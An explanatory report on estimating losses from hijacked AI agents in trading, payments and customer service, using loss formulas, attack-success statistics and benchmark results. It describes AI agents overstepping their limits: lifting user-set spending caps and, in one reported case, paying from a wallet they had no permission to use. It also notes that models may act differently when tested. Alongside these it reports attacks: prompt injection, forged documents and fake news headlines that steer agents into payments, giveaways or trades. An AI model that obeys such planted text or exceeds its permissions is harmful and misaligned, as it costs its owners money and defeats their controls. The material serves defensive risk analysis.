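# Estimating the losses from a hijacked AI agent: trading and customer-service scenarios

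## What a manipulated agent can do, and what a loss estimate says

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act as well as write text. For example, it may be able to place a trade, send a payment, grant a refund or change a customer's record. Outsiders can sometimes steer an agent into acting against its owner's interest, and the agent is then described as manipulated, or hijacked. A loss estimate is an attempt to put a figure on the damage before it happens.

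One well-known case involved tiny sums. In 2025 Anthropic let Claudius, an agent based on its Claude model, run a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal for three weeks. Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a chat service. It had a starting balance of $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The reporters tried to persuade it to give away its stock. One of them produced a PDF purporting to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation devoted to fun, along with forged notes of a board meeting. In the Journal's account, which To Vima republished, the notes recorded a vote to suspend all for-profit sales and to strip a second AI agent, the supervisor Seymour Cash, of its approval powers. Both agents accepted the forgery,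 and everything in the machine became free.

The $80 limit did nothing here. It applied to what Claudius bought, and the stock went out through what Claudius charged.

### Agents, tools and permissions

A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that looks up an order or sends a refund. The model writes the call and ordinary software carries it out. Permissions determine which tools the agent may call, on whose accounts, up to what amount, and whether a person has to approve first. In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) separates information risk, which comes from what a system writes, from action risk, which comes from what it does. A chatbot that explains a refund policy can mislead a customer, and if it has access to the refund system, it can also send money out of the company. According to Zhu, the degree of autonomy affects both how often claims arise and how large they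 are, so an insurer should ask what authority the owner has delegated before asking which model the agent uses.

An agent's exposure, which security engineers also call its blast radius, is the most that its permissions allow it to lose. A hard cap lowers the exposure by limiting the amount or the number of actions, and software outside the model enforces it. Outside enforcement matters because a loss estimate should not count on a cap that the agent can lift. In a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten frontier models bypassed policies that users had set and lifted the spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

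The best public numbers on how many agents hold this kind of authority come from the US retail broker Robinhood, which began letting customers connect outside agents to their accounts in May 2026. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, and agents were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day (Robinhood, 2026). That is about 200 uses per account per day, though a use can be either a price look-up or an order. The agent can reach only the money in the dedicated account. By default the customer must approve each trade, but they can turn this requirement off. Robinhood also announced agents built into its own app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described this as a rollout to millions of users on models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

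A month later Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts. The figure comes from a Chinese transcript of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Dividing it by the September count of accounts gives an average of roughly $1,700, though the true average was probably lower because the number of accounts had presumably grown since then. The potential loss from one typical account is therefore small, and the whole pool is small beside the nearly $400 billion that customers keep on the platform. Tenev also said that adoption was speeding up. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) names Interactive Brokers and Public.com as other brokers in the same business.

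Losses in customer service are harder to estimate. It would help to know how many agents have permission to issue refunds or credits or change accounts, but a count of chatbots does not show this because many only answer questions. Still, Zhu lists customer-service platforms, along with payment and trading systems, among the places where a model creates far more exposure than it would as a drafting aid.

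### Three ways in

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. The attacker puts it in an email, a file or a web page and waits for the agent to open it. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) traces the weakness to the way developers build agents. The model receives the developer's trusted instructions and outside data as one combined input, with no firm boundary between them. An order hidden in a supplier's invoice therefore arrives through the same channel as the owner's orders. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making crypto payments. That finding does not show how many agents complied, but attacks have caused real financial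 losses, as in the Grok and Bankr wallet theft.

Information injection works without any instruction. The attacker places false facts, such as a fake headline, where the agent looks for evidence. Wang and Saxena describe a trading agent as a function π with two inputs, a market snapshot m and a body of text x (news, posts, company data):

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

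The action is buy, sell or hold, and the two prices are levels at which the position closes automatically. The only thing the attacker in their study can do is add a sentence to x by posting it in public. The attack succeeds if the sentence changes the agent's action or quantity. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that succeed, however the test defines success. In their tests, prompt injection had an average success rate of 14%, against 62% for fabricated news. Their explanation is that a trading agent will not abandon its goal when a line tells it to ignore previous instructions, whereas its instructions tell it to act on news such as a chief executive's arrest.

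People fall for false news too. In April 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group, took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500 index lost $136 billion within three minutes. Unlike those hackers, the attacker in the 2026 tests did not need a trusted account.

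A thief who steals the login to an agent's control panel does not need to deceive the agent. The panel accepts instructions from anyone who is logged in, and the agent obeys them as designed. Tests of how well a model resists hostile text do not measure this risk. If the owner sets the agent's spending limit in the same panel, the thief can raise it, so a stolen password may lead to a much larger loss than a fake headline would.

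A real incident can involve more than one of the three routes. The forged board papers in the Journal's newsroom were false evidence about who was in charge, and they also carried an order. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" only for prompt injection, but a wider sense that covers all three routes is more practical for estimating losses, because the money is lost whichever route the attacker used. Each route still needs separate assumptions about how often it works and what stops it.

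### Manipulation and malfunction

An agent can also lose money with no outsider involved. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a crypto trading app. When it failed to get free tokens for testing, it paid the fees from a funded wallet that it had no permission to use. The episode took place on a test network and the tokens had little real value, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). This was a malfunction, meaning that the agent did something its owner had not authorised and no attacker wanted.

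Loss figures often combine losses from manipulation with losses from the agent's own mistakes. Zhu's list of ways an agent can cause a loss without a network breach ranges from made-up facts and flawed reasoning to prompt injection, which makes sense for an insurer who may have to pay for all of them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* gives a single total for the vending machine's giveaways, the console and the fish. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that at an earlier shop in the company's own office, Claudius lost money over time and also sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss because employees had goaded it. Some of these losses came from bad shopkeeping and some from manipulation, and a total doesn't show how much came from each.

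Losses from malfunctions and losses from attacks grow for different reasons. Malfunctions should rise roughly with use, so an agent that makes twice as many refund decisions should make about twice as many bad ones. An attacker chooses the moment, goes for the largest sum within reach, and repeats the attack if it works. The average loss from malfunctions will therefore tend to understate what a hijacked agent can lose. Telling malfunctions and attacks apart afterwards depends on records of the information the agent had when it acted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, creates such records for disputed transactions. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) objects that these records don't help a buyer whose agent has bought something the buyer never approved.

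### What the estimate states

A usable estimate specifies an event, a period, the party whose loss it counts, and an amount. In an invented example, an outsider gets a retailer's customer-service agent to approve false refunds over one weekend, and the retailer pays out $50,000. An estimate missing any of the four parts is hard to use. "Refund fraud through the agent could cost $50,000" leaves unclear whether the loss is per weekend or per year, and whether it falls on the retailer or its payment processor.

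The $50,000 is the direct loss, meaning money or goods that leave through the agent's own actions. Its size depends mainly on the loss rate (money lost per minute while the manipulated agent runs) and the time to stop. The time to stop is the detection delay, from the first harmful action until someone or something notices, plus the time then needed to halt the agent. Secondary costs result from the incident and include investigation, manual work while the agent is offline, compensation, fines and lost customers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that these come to $25,000 and that the retailer recovers 40% of the refunds (its recovery rate). The loss from the same weekend can then be correctly reported as $75,000 before recoveries or $55,000 after them, or as $50,000 or $30,000 if only refunds are counted.

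Loss estimates can differ even for an AI agent running a vending machine. Slashdot reported in its headline that Claudius lost hundreds of dollars, while The Decoder reported a loss of more than $1,000. Valuing the stock at cost in one estimate and at shelf price in the other would be enough to produce a gap like that.

Trading losses are also easy to misjudge. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a successful injection led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power in the direction the attacker wanted. That $16,000 is a loss only to the extent that the price then moves against the trade. The estimate depends even more on whose loss is counted. When a hijacked agent sells shares too cheaply, its owner loses and the buyer gains, while the broker loses nothing unless it compensates the customer. The $136 billion figure from 2013 was a fall in the market value of shares, most of which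 nobody sold in those three minutes.

How often an attack succeeds is also a separate question from how much harm it does. CAISI compared five tasks that a hijacked agent might carry out, from sending a harmless email to copying a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Both the success rate and the harm varied widely between tasks. CAISI argued that a low success rate for data theft is no reason to dismiss the risk.

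A scenario estimate answers only the second question. It gives the loss that would follow if the described event happened, and makes no claim that it will. A forecast needs probabilities. Suppose the retailer believes that in any year there is a 95% chance of no incident, a 4% chance of the $50,000 weekend and a 1% chance of a $1,000,000 disaster in which the attack runs unnoticed for weeks (invented figures again). The expected loss is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probability:

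0.95 × $0 + 0.04 × $50,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $12,000 a year

The tail loss, here the loss in the worst 1% of years, is $1,000,000. This is consistent with a $50,000 loss in the weekend scenario and a yearly average of $12,000, because the three figures measure different things. The disaster accounts for five-sixths of the average, and it is also the outcome the retailer knows least about.

### Who makes the estimates

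A firm that runs an agent mostly wants to set limits, such as how large a refund can go through without human approval or how much cash to leave in the account the agent can reach. A scenario estimate is often enough for this, because the firm can compare the loss with and without a cap even if it doesn't know how likely the attack is. The firm usually counts its own loss, after recoveries.

An insurer collects premiums every year but pays claims only in some years, so it needs the probabilities of losses as well as their size. It uses the expected loss to set the premium and the tail loss to decide how much capital to hold. Public loss data on agents are scarce. Zhu expects the business to develop as cyber insurance did, with pricing based on exposure and scenarios until enough claims accumulate. An insurer also needs to know how many of its customers run the same model from the same vendor,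 because one successful attack could produce claims from many of them at once.

Financial supervisors start from that last worry and care less about any single owner. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a Bank of England warning from mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. The warning includes no probability. The paper also cites 13 questions that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent in June to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" among trading agents. Supervisors cannot just add up the firms' own loss estimates. Each broker may be right that one misled account loses little at today's prices, but the sum will be too low if thousands of accounts sell the same share in the same minute and push the price down. In a Wolters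 Kluwer survey that the paper also cites, 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or protocols for reporting failures, so supervisors cannot assume that banks would stop a misbehaving model quickly.

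## The basic calculation: exposure, loss rate and time to stop

The simplest case is a hijacked agent that repeats one harmful action until someone stops it. Its loss rate is:

loss rate = harmful actions per minute × value per action

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and an outsider gets it to pay false invoices. It makes four $500 payments a minute (all numbers here are invented), so the loss rate is $2,000 a minute. If the company halts the agent 60 minutes after the first false payment, it will have lost $120,000.

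This multiplication works only while the agent still has money to send. Suppose its permissions let it reach $200,000. At $2,000 a minute, the money runs out after 100 minutes. If the company takes 180 minutes to halt the agent, the multiplication gives $360,000, but the direct loss is only $200,000. The direct loss is therefore either the exposure or the loss rate multiplied by the time to stop, whichever is smaller.

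The company then gets some of the money back. With a recovery rate of 25%, it finally loses $90,000 in the 60-minute case and $150,000 in the 180-minute case. Secondary costs come on top, and the recovery rate does not reduce them, because nobody refunds the hours that staff spend on the investigation. The whole formula is:

loss = min(exposure, loss rate × time to stop) × (1 − recovery rate) + secondary cost

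If secondary costs are $30,000 in both cases, the totals are $120,000 and $180,000. In practice, the secondary costs would probably differ, since staff would have to trace 240 false payments in the first case and 400 in the second.

### Before and after the money runs out

Dividing the exposure by the loss rate gives the time until the money runs out, which is 100 minutes here. Which input matters most depends on whether the company stops the agent before or after that point. The table shows the loss when one input is changed at a time, after recoveries and excluding secondary costs.

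| Change | Stopped after 60 minutes | Stopped after 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| Time to stop halved | $45,000 | $135,000 |
| Loss rate halved | $45,000 | $135,000 |
| Exposure halved to $100,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Recovery rate doubled to 50% | $60,000 | $100,000 |

The loss grows in proportion to time until the money runs out at minute 100, so halving a time to stop of less than 100 minutes halves the loss. Cutting the response from 180 minutes to 120 saves nothing, and cutting it to 90 saves $15,000 because it stops the agent 10 minutes before the money runs out. In the slow case, the company gains far more by lowering the exposure or improving recovery.

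So a company choosing between faster monitoring and a lower limit should first work out when the money would run out, which could be almost immediately. If the bill-paying agent could send the whole $200,000 in one payment, even the fastest alarm after that payment would come too late.

The time to stop also includes the time someone takes to act on an alarm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed but not yet validated framework for evaluating AI systems, defines the chance of containing a failure as the product of the probabilities that someone detects it, that they then act in time, and that the action works. If nobody acts in time, even perfect detection prevents no loss. In the bill-paying example, if an alarm goes off at minute 10 but nobody reads it until minute 100, the loss is still $200,000.

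Srivastava warns that "Nominal exposure is not a loss estimate". In the 60-minute case, for example, doubling the exposure to $400,000 would leave the loss unchanged. The exposure can also shrink during the day. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), an attacker who takes over a sub-agent, an agent to which another agent has delegated part of a job, can do no more damage than its permissions and remaining budget allow, and neither can exceed those of the agent above it. If the $200,000 were a daily budget and the bill-paying agent had already paid $50,000 in real bills, the attacker could reach $150,000, and the money would run out at minute 75. This limit holds only if software deducts each payment from the budget before the payment goes out. Otherwise, several payments sent at once could together exceed the budget.

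### When one kind of action carries most of the loss

Every false payment in the example has the same value. Many agents can take several kinds of harmful action, and their loss rate is a sum:

loss rate = (number of A per minute × value of A) + (number of B per minute × value of B) + …

The loss from a single mistake can vary widely. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) assigns prices to the mistakes of an agent that reads sensor data from machines and orders maintenance. If an attacker suppresses a repair that a failing machine needs, the machine may break down, which is priced at $50,000. If the attacker has a healthy machine serviced, the false alarm costs $200. Smaller errors, such as a wrong part number, cost roughly $100 to $2,000. The researchers set these prices for their tests rather than taking them from records of actual losses.

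At these prices, one missed breakdown costs as much as 250 false alarms. In an invented batch of 100 bad decisions, 98 false alarms would cost $19,600 and 2 missed breakdowns would cost $100,000, so 2% of the actions would cause 84% of the loss. Something similar happened in one of the team's simulated attacks, in which the attacker quietly raised the predicted remaining life of failing engines. The attack succeeded on about 2.5% of the decisions it targeted, and the average cost came to $840 a decision. (The two figures do not quite fit together, since 2.5% of $50,000 is $1,250, but missed breakdowns make up most of the cost either way.)

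Omitting a cost can distort the result as much as pricing it wrongly. Arunkumar and colleagues charge nothing for an inspection, and they point out that this made an undefended agent appear to cost nothing under one attack, because the agent ignored the sensor readings altogether. They do charge $45, for half an hour of a planner's time, whenever the agent refers a decision to a person. Under another attack, the agent takes no harmful actions but refers 96% of its decisions to staff. This costs $43 a decision, all of it in labour, but a formula that counted only harmful actions would put the loss at zero.

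For the bill-paying agent, the equivalent of a missed breakdown might be a change to a supplier's bank details. This takes one action and moves no money at first, but the supplier's next genuine invoice payment goes to the attacker. If that invoice is for $60,000 (an invented figure), the change causes the same loss as 120 false payments.

### From one scenario to expected harm

The loss formula gives a scenario estimate, so it leaves out how likely a hijacking is. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, add that probability by adapting the standard formula for credit risk. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views. For a loan, a bank calculates:

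expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

The probability of default is the chance that the borrower fails to repay within some period. Loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank never gets back, and exposure at default is the amount owed at that moment. An invented loan of $1,000,000, with a 2% chance of default and 40% of the debt lost if it happens, has an expected loss of $8,000. The version for an agent covers one bounded task, such as a customer session:

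expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity given harm × blast radius

The probability of a harmful action grows with the number of steps the agent takes before a person checks its work. If each step has a chance h of being harmful and there are T steps, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Nagaraj and Lee use an h of 0.4% and 12 steps for illustration, which gives a probability of 4.7%. With 24 steps, it is 9.2%. Under their formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the probability, although they describe the growth as faster than proportional.

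Severity given harm is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that is not reversed. The reversed share is the chance of detecting the action in time multiplied by the chance of then reversing it. If a company detects 80% of false payments in time and reverses half of those (invented figures), it reverses 40% of them all, and severity is 60% of the original harm.

Blast radius takes the place of the amount a borrower owes, and Nagaraj and Lee argue for measuring it under attack conditions. Borrowers in trouble tend to draw on their unused credit before defaulting, so banks count part of it as exposure. An attacker can likewise use permissions that the agent holds but rarely needs.

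The bill-paying example fits this formula if severity means the share of the reachable money that the company finally loses. That share is 45% when the company stops the agent after 60 minutes ($90,000 of $200,000) and 75% after 180 minutes. With an invented 2% chance of a hijacking each year, the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.45 × $200,000 = $1,800 a year with the 60-minute stop and $3,000 a year with the 180-minute stop.

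The time to stop is not a separate term here because it is now part of severity. An analyst can therefore easily count fast detection twice, once as a shorter time to stop and again as a higher chance of reversing the payments. The role of exposure is also easy to misread. If the blast radius doubled in the 60-minute case, the company would still lose $90,000, so the severity would have to fall from 45% to 22.5%. Leaving it at 45% would wrongly double the expected harm.

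### Where the banking analogy breaks

Nagaraj and Lee list three differences between loans and agents. The first is that a credit model produces an estimate, which a bank officer or another system then acts on, usually after some time for review, whereas an agent's output is the payment itself. How wrong the model was therefore matters less than how far the action reaches and whether anyone can undo it.

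Attacks also differ from loan defaults, which rise in a recession, because attackers study defences and look for ways around them. Past frequencies are therefore a poor guide to future ones. The paper adds that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, which makes even a clean test record less reassuring.

The remaining difference concerns capital, the money a bank holds to absorb losses beyond the expected ones. A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises. But an agent may also leak customer records or break a rule, and those harms have no agreed dollar value. Safeguards are not interchangeable like dollars, and no reserve can make leaked data secret again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that some harms need to be prevented because holding money against them would not help.

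This argument is convincing for leaked data but weaker for payments. A company that permanently loses $150,000 can replace it from its reserves, as a bank does when a borrower never repays, although the paper lists irrevocable transfers among the harms that a reserve cannot undo. An owner that counts only its own financial losses can still hold capital against a hijacked agent if it has some idea of how much it might need.

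The analogy has no regulatory force either. The paper builds on US supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk, but Srivastava notes that the supervisors replaced it in April 2026 with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI.

### When the factors rise together

Multiplying the average values of the factors in the expected-harm formula gives the wrong answer if the factors tend to be high at the same time.

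Suppose that nine weeks in ten are ordinary for an agent and one in ten brings an attack (invented figures again):

| | Ordinary week | Attack week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harmful action | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Share of reachable money lost | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| Reachable money | $50,000 | $200,000 | $65,000 |
| Expected harm | $100 | $80,000 | $8,090 |

Multiplying the average exposure, loss rate and time to stop gives about $1,000. The true average loss is $8,090, because the attack raises all three factors in the same week. Almost all of the expected loss comes from attack weeks, and averaging each factor separately mixes those weeks with ordinary ones in which little can go wrong.

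Nagaraj and Lee found the same effect in a simulation of 500,000 sessions of a customer-operations agent, 3% of which involved an attack. In an attack, the chance of a harmful step rose from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share fell from 85% to 25%, and the blast radius grew by a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the averages gave an expected financial loss of $838 per session, but the simulated average was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The inputs are illustrative, so the roughly twofold difference between the two loss figures can't be used to correct estimates for other agents.

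The remedy is to estimate each factor under the conditions that the previous ones describe. Srivastava writes expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability of harm given that failure, times the average severity given both, which makes the product exact. In the invented example, a harmful action occurs in 5.9% of weeks and the average loss in those weeks is about $137,000, which again gives an expected loss of $8,090 a week. The bill-paying company therefore needs to estimate what share of payments it would recover after a hijacking. Its recovery rate on ordinary billing mistakes will probably be too optimistic, because a thief won't return the money as an honest supplier would return a duplicate payment.

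Averages can also overstate the loss. A thief may take money slowly to avoid notice, in which case a low loss rate goes with a long time to stop. Suppose one attack takes $2,000 a minute for 60 minutes and another takes $500 a minute for six hours. The losses are $120,000 and $180,000, an average of $150,000. Multiplying the average rate by the average time gives $262,500, which is more than the account holds.

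An owner who deploys AI more widely can raise several factors in the calculation at once. The theoretical model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) assumes that wider use of AI in a firm increases both the chance of a breach and the damage it does. The chance is deployment divided by the sum of deployment and security spending, and the damage is proportional to deployment. If deployment and spending are both 1, the chance of a breach is one half. If deployment doubles and spending stays the same, the chance rises to two thirds and the damage doubles. The expected loss is then about 2.7 times what it was, so a firm that only doubled its old estimate would underestimate the loss.

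Security analysts argued about multiplying factors like these long before AI agents existed. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Definition of Risk* describes the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence as widely used. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised methods that multiply the three parts to set priorities for protecting US infrastructure. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the three parts as a suitable way to break risk down, but called risk a function of them, which leaves open how to combine them.

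Brown and Cox (2011) go further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They argue that the probabilities depend on what the attacker knows and may change in response to the defender's own analysis. In one of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, so the defender expects B and protects only against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that the attacker switches to A. Splitting the defence between the two would then save 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B.

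Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough, so the success rate of actual attacks depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait. Someone planning to hijack the bill-paying agent could wait for a Friday evening just before a large batch of invoices falls due, when the account is full and nobody is in the office. The company should estimate its loss from that evening's balance and staffing, because conditions then may be much worse than the average for the year.

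## How often an attack succeeds, and why test results are not yearly frequencies

The 2% yearly chance of a hijacking in the bill-paying example was invented, and a real company would need to estimate its own. It can't do this from the attack success rates that developers and researchers publish for their models alone, because those rates measure how often attacks succeed after reaching the agent and leave out how many attacks will arrive in a year.

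### Inside a hijacking test

Much of the published evidence comes from AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat service Slack and a bank account. Each test case pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one. In the banking setting, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill, and a past transaction that the agent reads while doing so contains an order to send money to the attacker. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) lists three tools that can carry out such an order: one sends money, one schedules a payment and one changes a scheduled payment. The framework has 949 pairs of tasks, 144 of them in banking, according to *SecOPD* (2026).

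Software then decides whether the attack succeeded by checking which tools the agent called and the final state of the simulated accounts (*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, 2026). AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details. *Render Before Reading* (2026) adds a looser count that includes failed attempts, such as a payment order with a wrong or missing detail. The strict count is better for estimating money lost, and the looser one for estimating how often the attacker controlled the agent.

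Even a strict count of zero successful attacks can mislead. *Render Before Reading* reports one set of trials in which no attack succeeded, but in the logs the agents had often put off financial actions whose details were unclear. They hesitated less when instructed to act more independently. A company that tells its agent to pay bills without asking questions therefore can't rely on a result of zero from tests of a more hesitant agent.

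A US government evaluation shows how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker's effort. In January 2025, CAISI published early results for an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that was then among the best at resisting hijacking. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workspace tasks to write new attacks for this model. When they tried these attacks on workspace tasks they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, including the bank, although the team had not written them for those.

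CAISI also repeated its attacks on five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to sending a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. The model is now more than two years old, so all of these percentages are too old to use in a current estimate. The jump from 11% to 81% is still useful to know about, because a company that tests its agent only against known attacks would have seen the 11%.

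### Results for 2026 models

The simplest attacks rarely work on newer models. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, plain commands hidden in the data succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on every model except Llama-3.1-8B, a small model on which they succeeded 13.4% of the time.

Attacks that adapt to their target succeed more often. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for the AgentDojo tasks instead of replaying a fixed list. Against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time with no defence. A filter called PIGuard cut that to zero, but the adaptive attacks still succeeded 13.2% of the time in banking and 8.2% overall. The filter also cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, which few businesses would accept.

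The owner's instructions also affect how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* sorts user tasks by how much they leave for the agent to decide. In banking, with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open tasks, 23.2% on the middle group and 13.9% on fully specified ones. Asking an agent to "deal with this month's bills" is therefore probably riskier than asking it to "pay this supplier $500", even with the same model and permissions.

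For the leading commercial models, the most useful figures come from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs competitions in which people try to hijack AI models. Its benchmark reuses attacks from those competitions, including some that are meant to cause unintended payments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. On the same benchmark, the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic now has a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) came out in September.

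That month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol therefore has two scores, 20.0% and 27.0%, on what looks like the same test, but the attacks differed. Anthropic used 1,130 from early 2026, and OpenAI used 1,810, including some from a later competition. These differences also mean that Astra's 8.5% does not show that it is four times as easy to hijack as Opus 5. Both sets consist of selected attacks. Anthropic's contains attacks that had worked well across several models, so an average attacker would probably succeed less often.

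In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of injections from outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and took the test's evaluations from the same programme, so the Gray Swan result is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

In one test, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations such an agent meets, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce 129 failures about one time in twenty. They are not a random sample, so 2.3% is not a safe upper limit.

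The Astra card also reports that, with the default rules on when to ask for confirmation, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of a set of workplace tests. These tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to provoke mistakes, so the figure belongs in an estimate of malfunctions rather than of attack success.

### False news and trading agents

All of these tests measure prompt injection. In Wang and Saxena's October 2026 study of trading agents, false information worked 62% of the time and prompt injection 14%. The study covered 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions. For each stock, they recorded the agent's decision without an attack, then ran it again with an attack, ten times per attack in the main test. In 150 reruns without an attack, the agent's decision never changed, so random variation does not explain the result.

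The 14% average slightly understates how often prompt injection succeeds, because one of the four types of injection told the agent to misuse its tools, and this agent had none. Without that type, the average is 16%.

The 62% is an average over very different attacks. Reports that the chief executive had been arrested, or that the finance chief had resigned after admitting inflated revenue, changed the decision every time on all 15 stocks. Vague claims about market mood worked 51% of the time. Wording also mattered. In a smaller test on one stock, the arrest story's success rate fell from 100% to zero when Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent tone. The agent was apparently responding to the style of a news flash, and any forger can copy that style.

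Presentation had a similarly large effect. In the main test, the false item appeared in a separate block labeled as adversarial, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored it every time. When the same text appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed, it changed the model's decision in 46% of trials. The label and the position changed together, so the test can't separate their effects. But a real forger would not label the headline, so 46% is the more relevant rate. Three other models, from OpenAI and Google, had rates of 60% to 72% in the ordinary feed. All four rates come from the 12 strongest attacks on three stocks and would probably be lower for a typical false story.

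GPT-5, a stronger reasoning model, changed its decision in 45% of cases on five selected attacks, about the same as the older GPT-4o at 44%. But it ignored the bad news about executives for the two stocks it was not planning to trade. The GPT-5 test kept the warning label, so the rate in an ordinary feed could be higher.

Wang and Saxena also tested whether other news would drown out the fake headline. They added up to 240 other headlines to the feed for three stocks, and the attack still succeeded in all 60 runs. The extra headlines were synthetic items about the general market, recycled from a pool of twelve. A genuine report that the chief executive was at work as usual might have countered the fake, but they did not test one.

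Most of these models are old. GPT-4o-mini, which ran the main agent, and GPT-4o date from 2024, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are from 2026, but Anthropic had released Sonnet 5 by July. Wang and Saxena defend using cheap, fast models by arguing that a trader must react before the news goes stale and that retail users won't pay much per decision. Newer cheap models are not obviously safer, since three of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna, each sold a whole position after one fake headline in Wang and Saxena's September study.

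In a separate set of tests with fake events, 87% of the successful attacks produced the exact action the attacker intended, not just a change of decision.

### Repeated steps and repeated attempts

Nagaraj and Lee's formula for an agent that takes T steps, each with a chance h of being harmful, assumes that the steps are independent:

probability of at least one harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)^T

With h = 0.001, this gives a probability of 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200. Doubling the steps at most doubles the probability, because a probability of p for T steps becomes 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² for 2T steps. For small h, that is close to 2p, so the probability grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, although the paper calls the growth super-linear.

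The probability can grow faster if h rises as the agent works, for instance because the agent has already accepted a false document and builds on it. Suppose h is 0.001 for the first 100 steps and 0.002 for the next 100 (invented figures). The probability after 200 steps is then 25.9%, more than double the 9.5% after 100. So the claim could be true of some real agents, but only if h changes, and the formula keeps h constant.

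The same formula applies to an attacker who tries repeatedly, with T as the number of attempts, and here we can check it against published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results for up to 100 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. VentureBeat gives figures for a Claude Opus 4.6 agent controlling a computer screen without extra safeguards. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the one-attempt rate.

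| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

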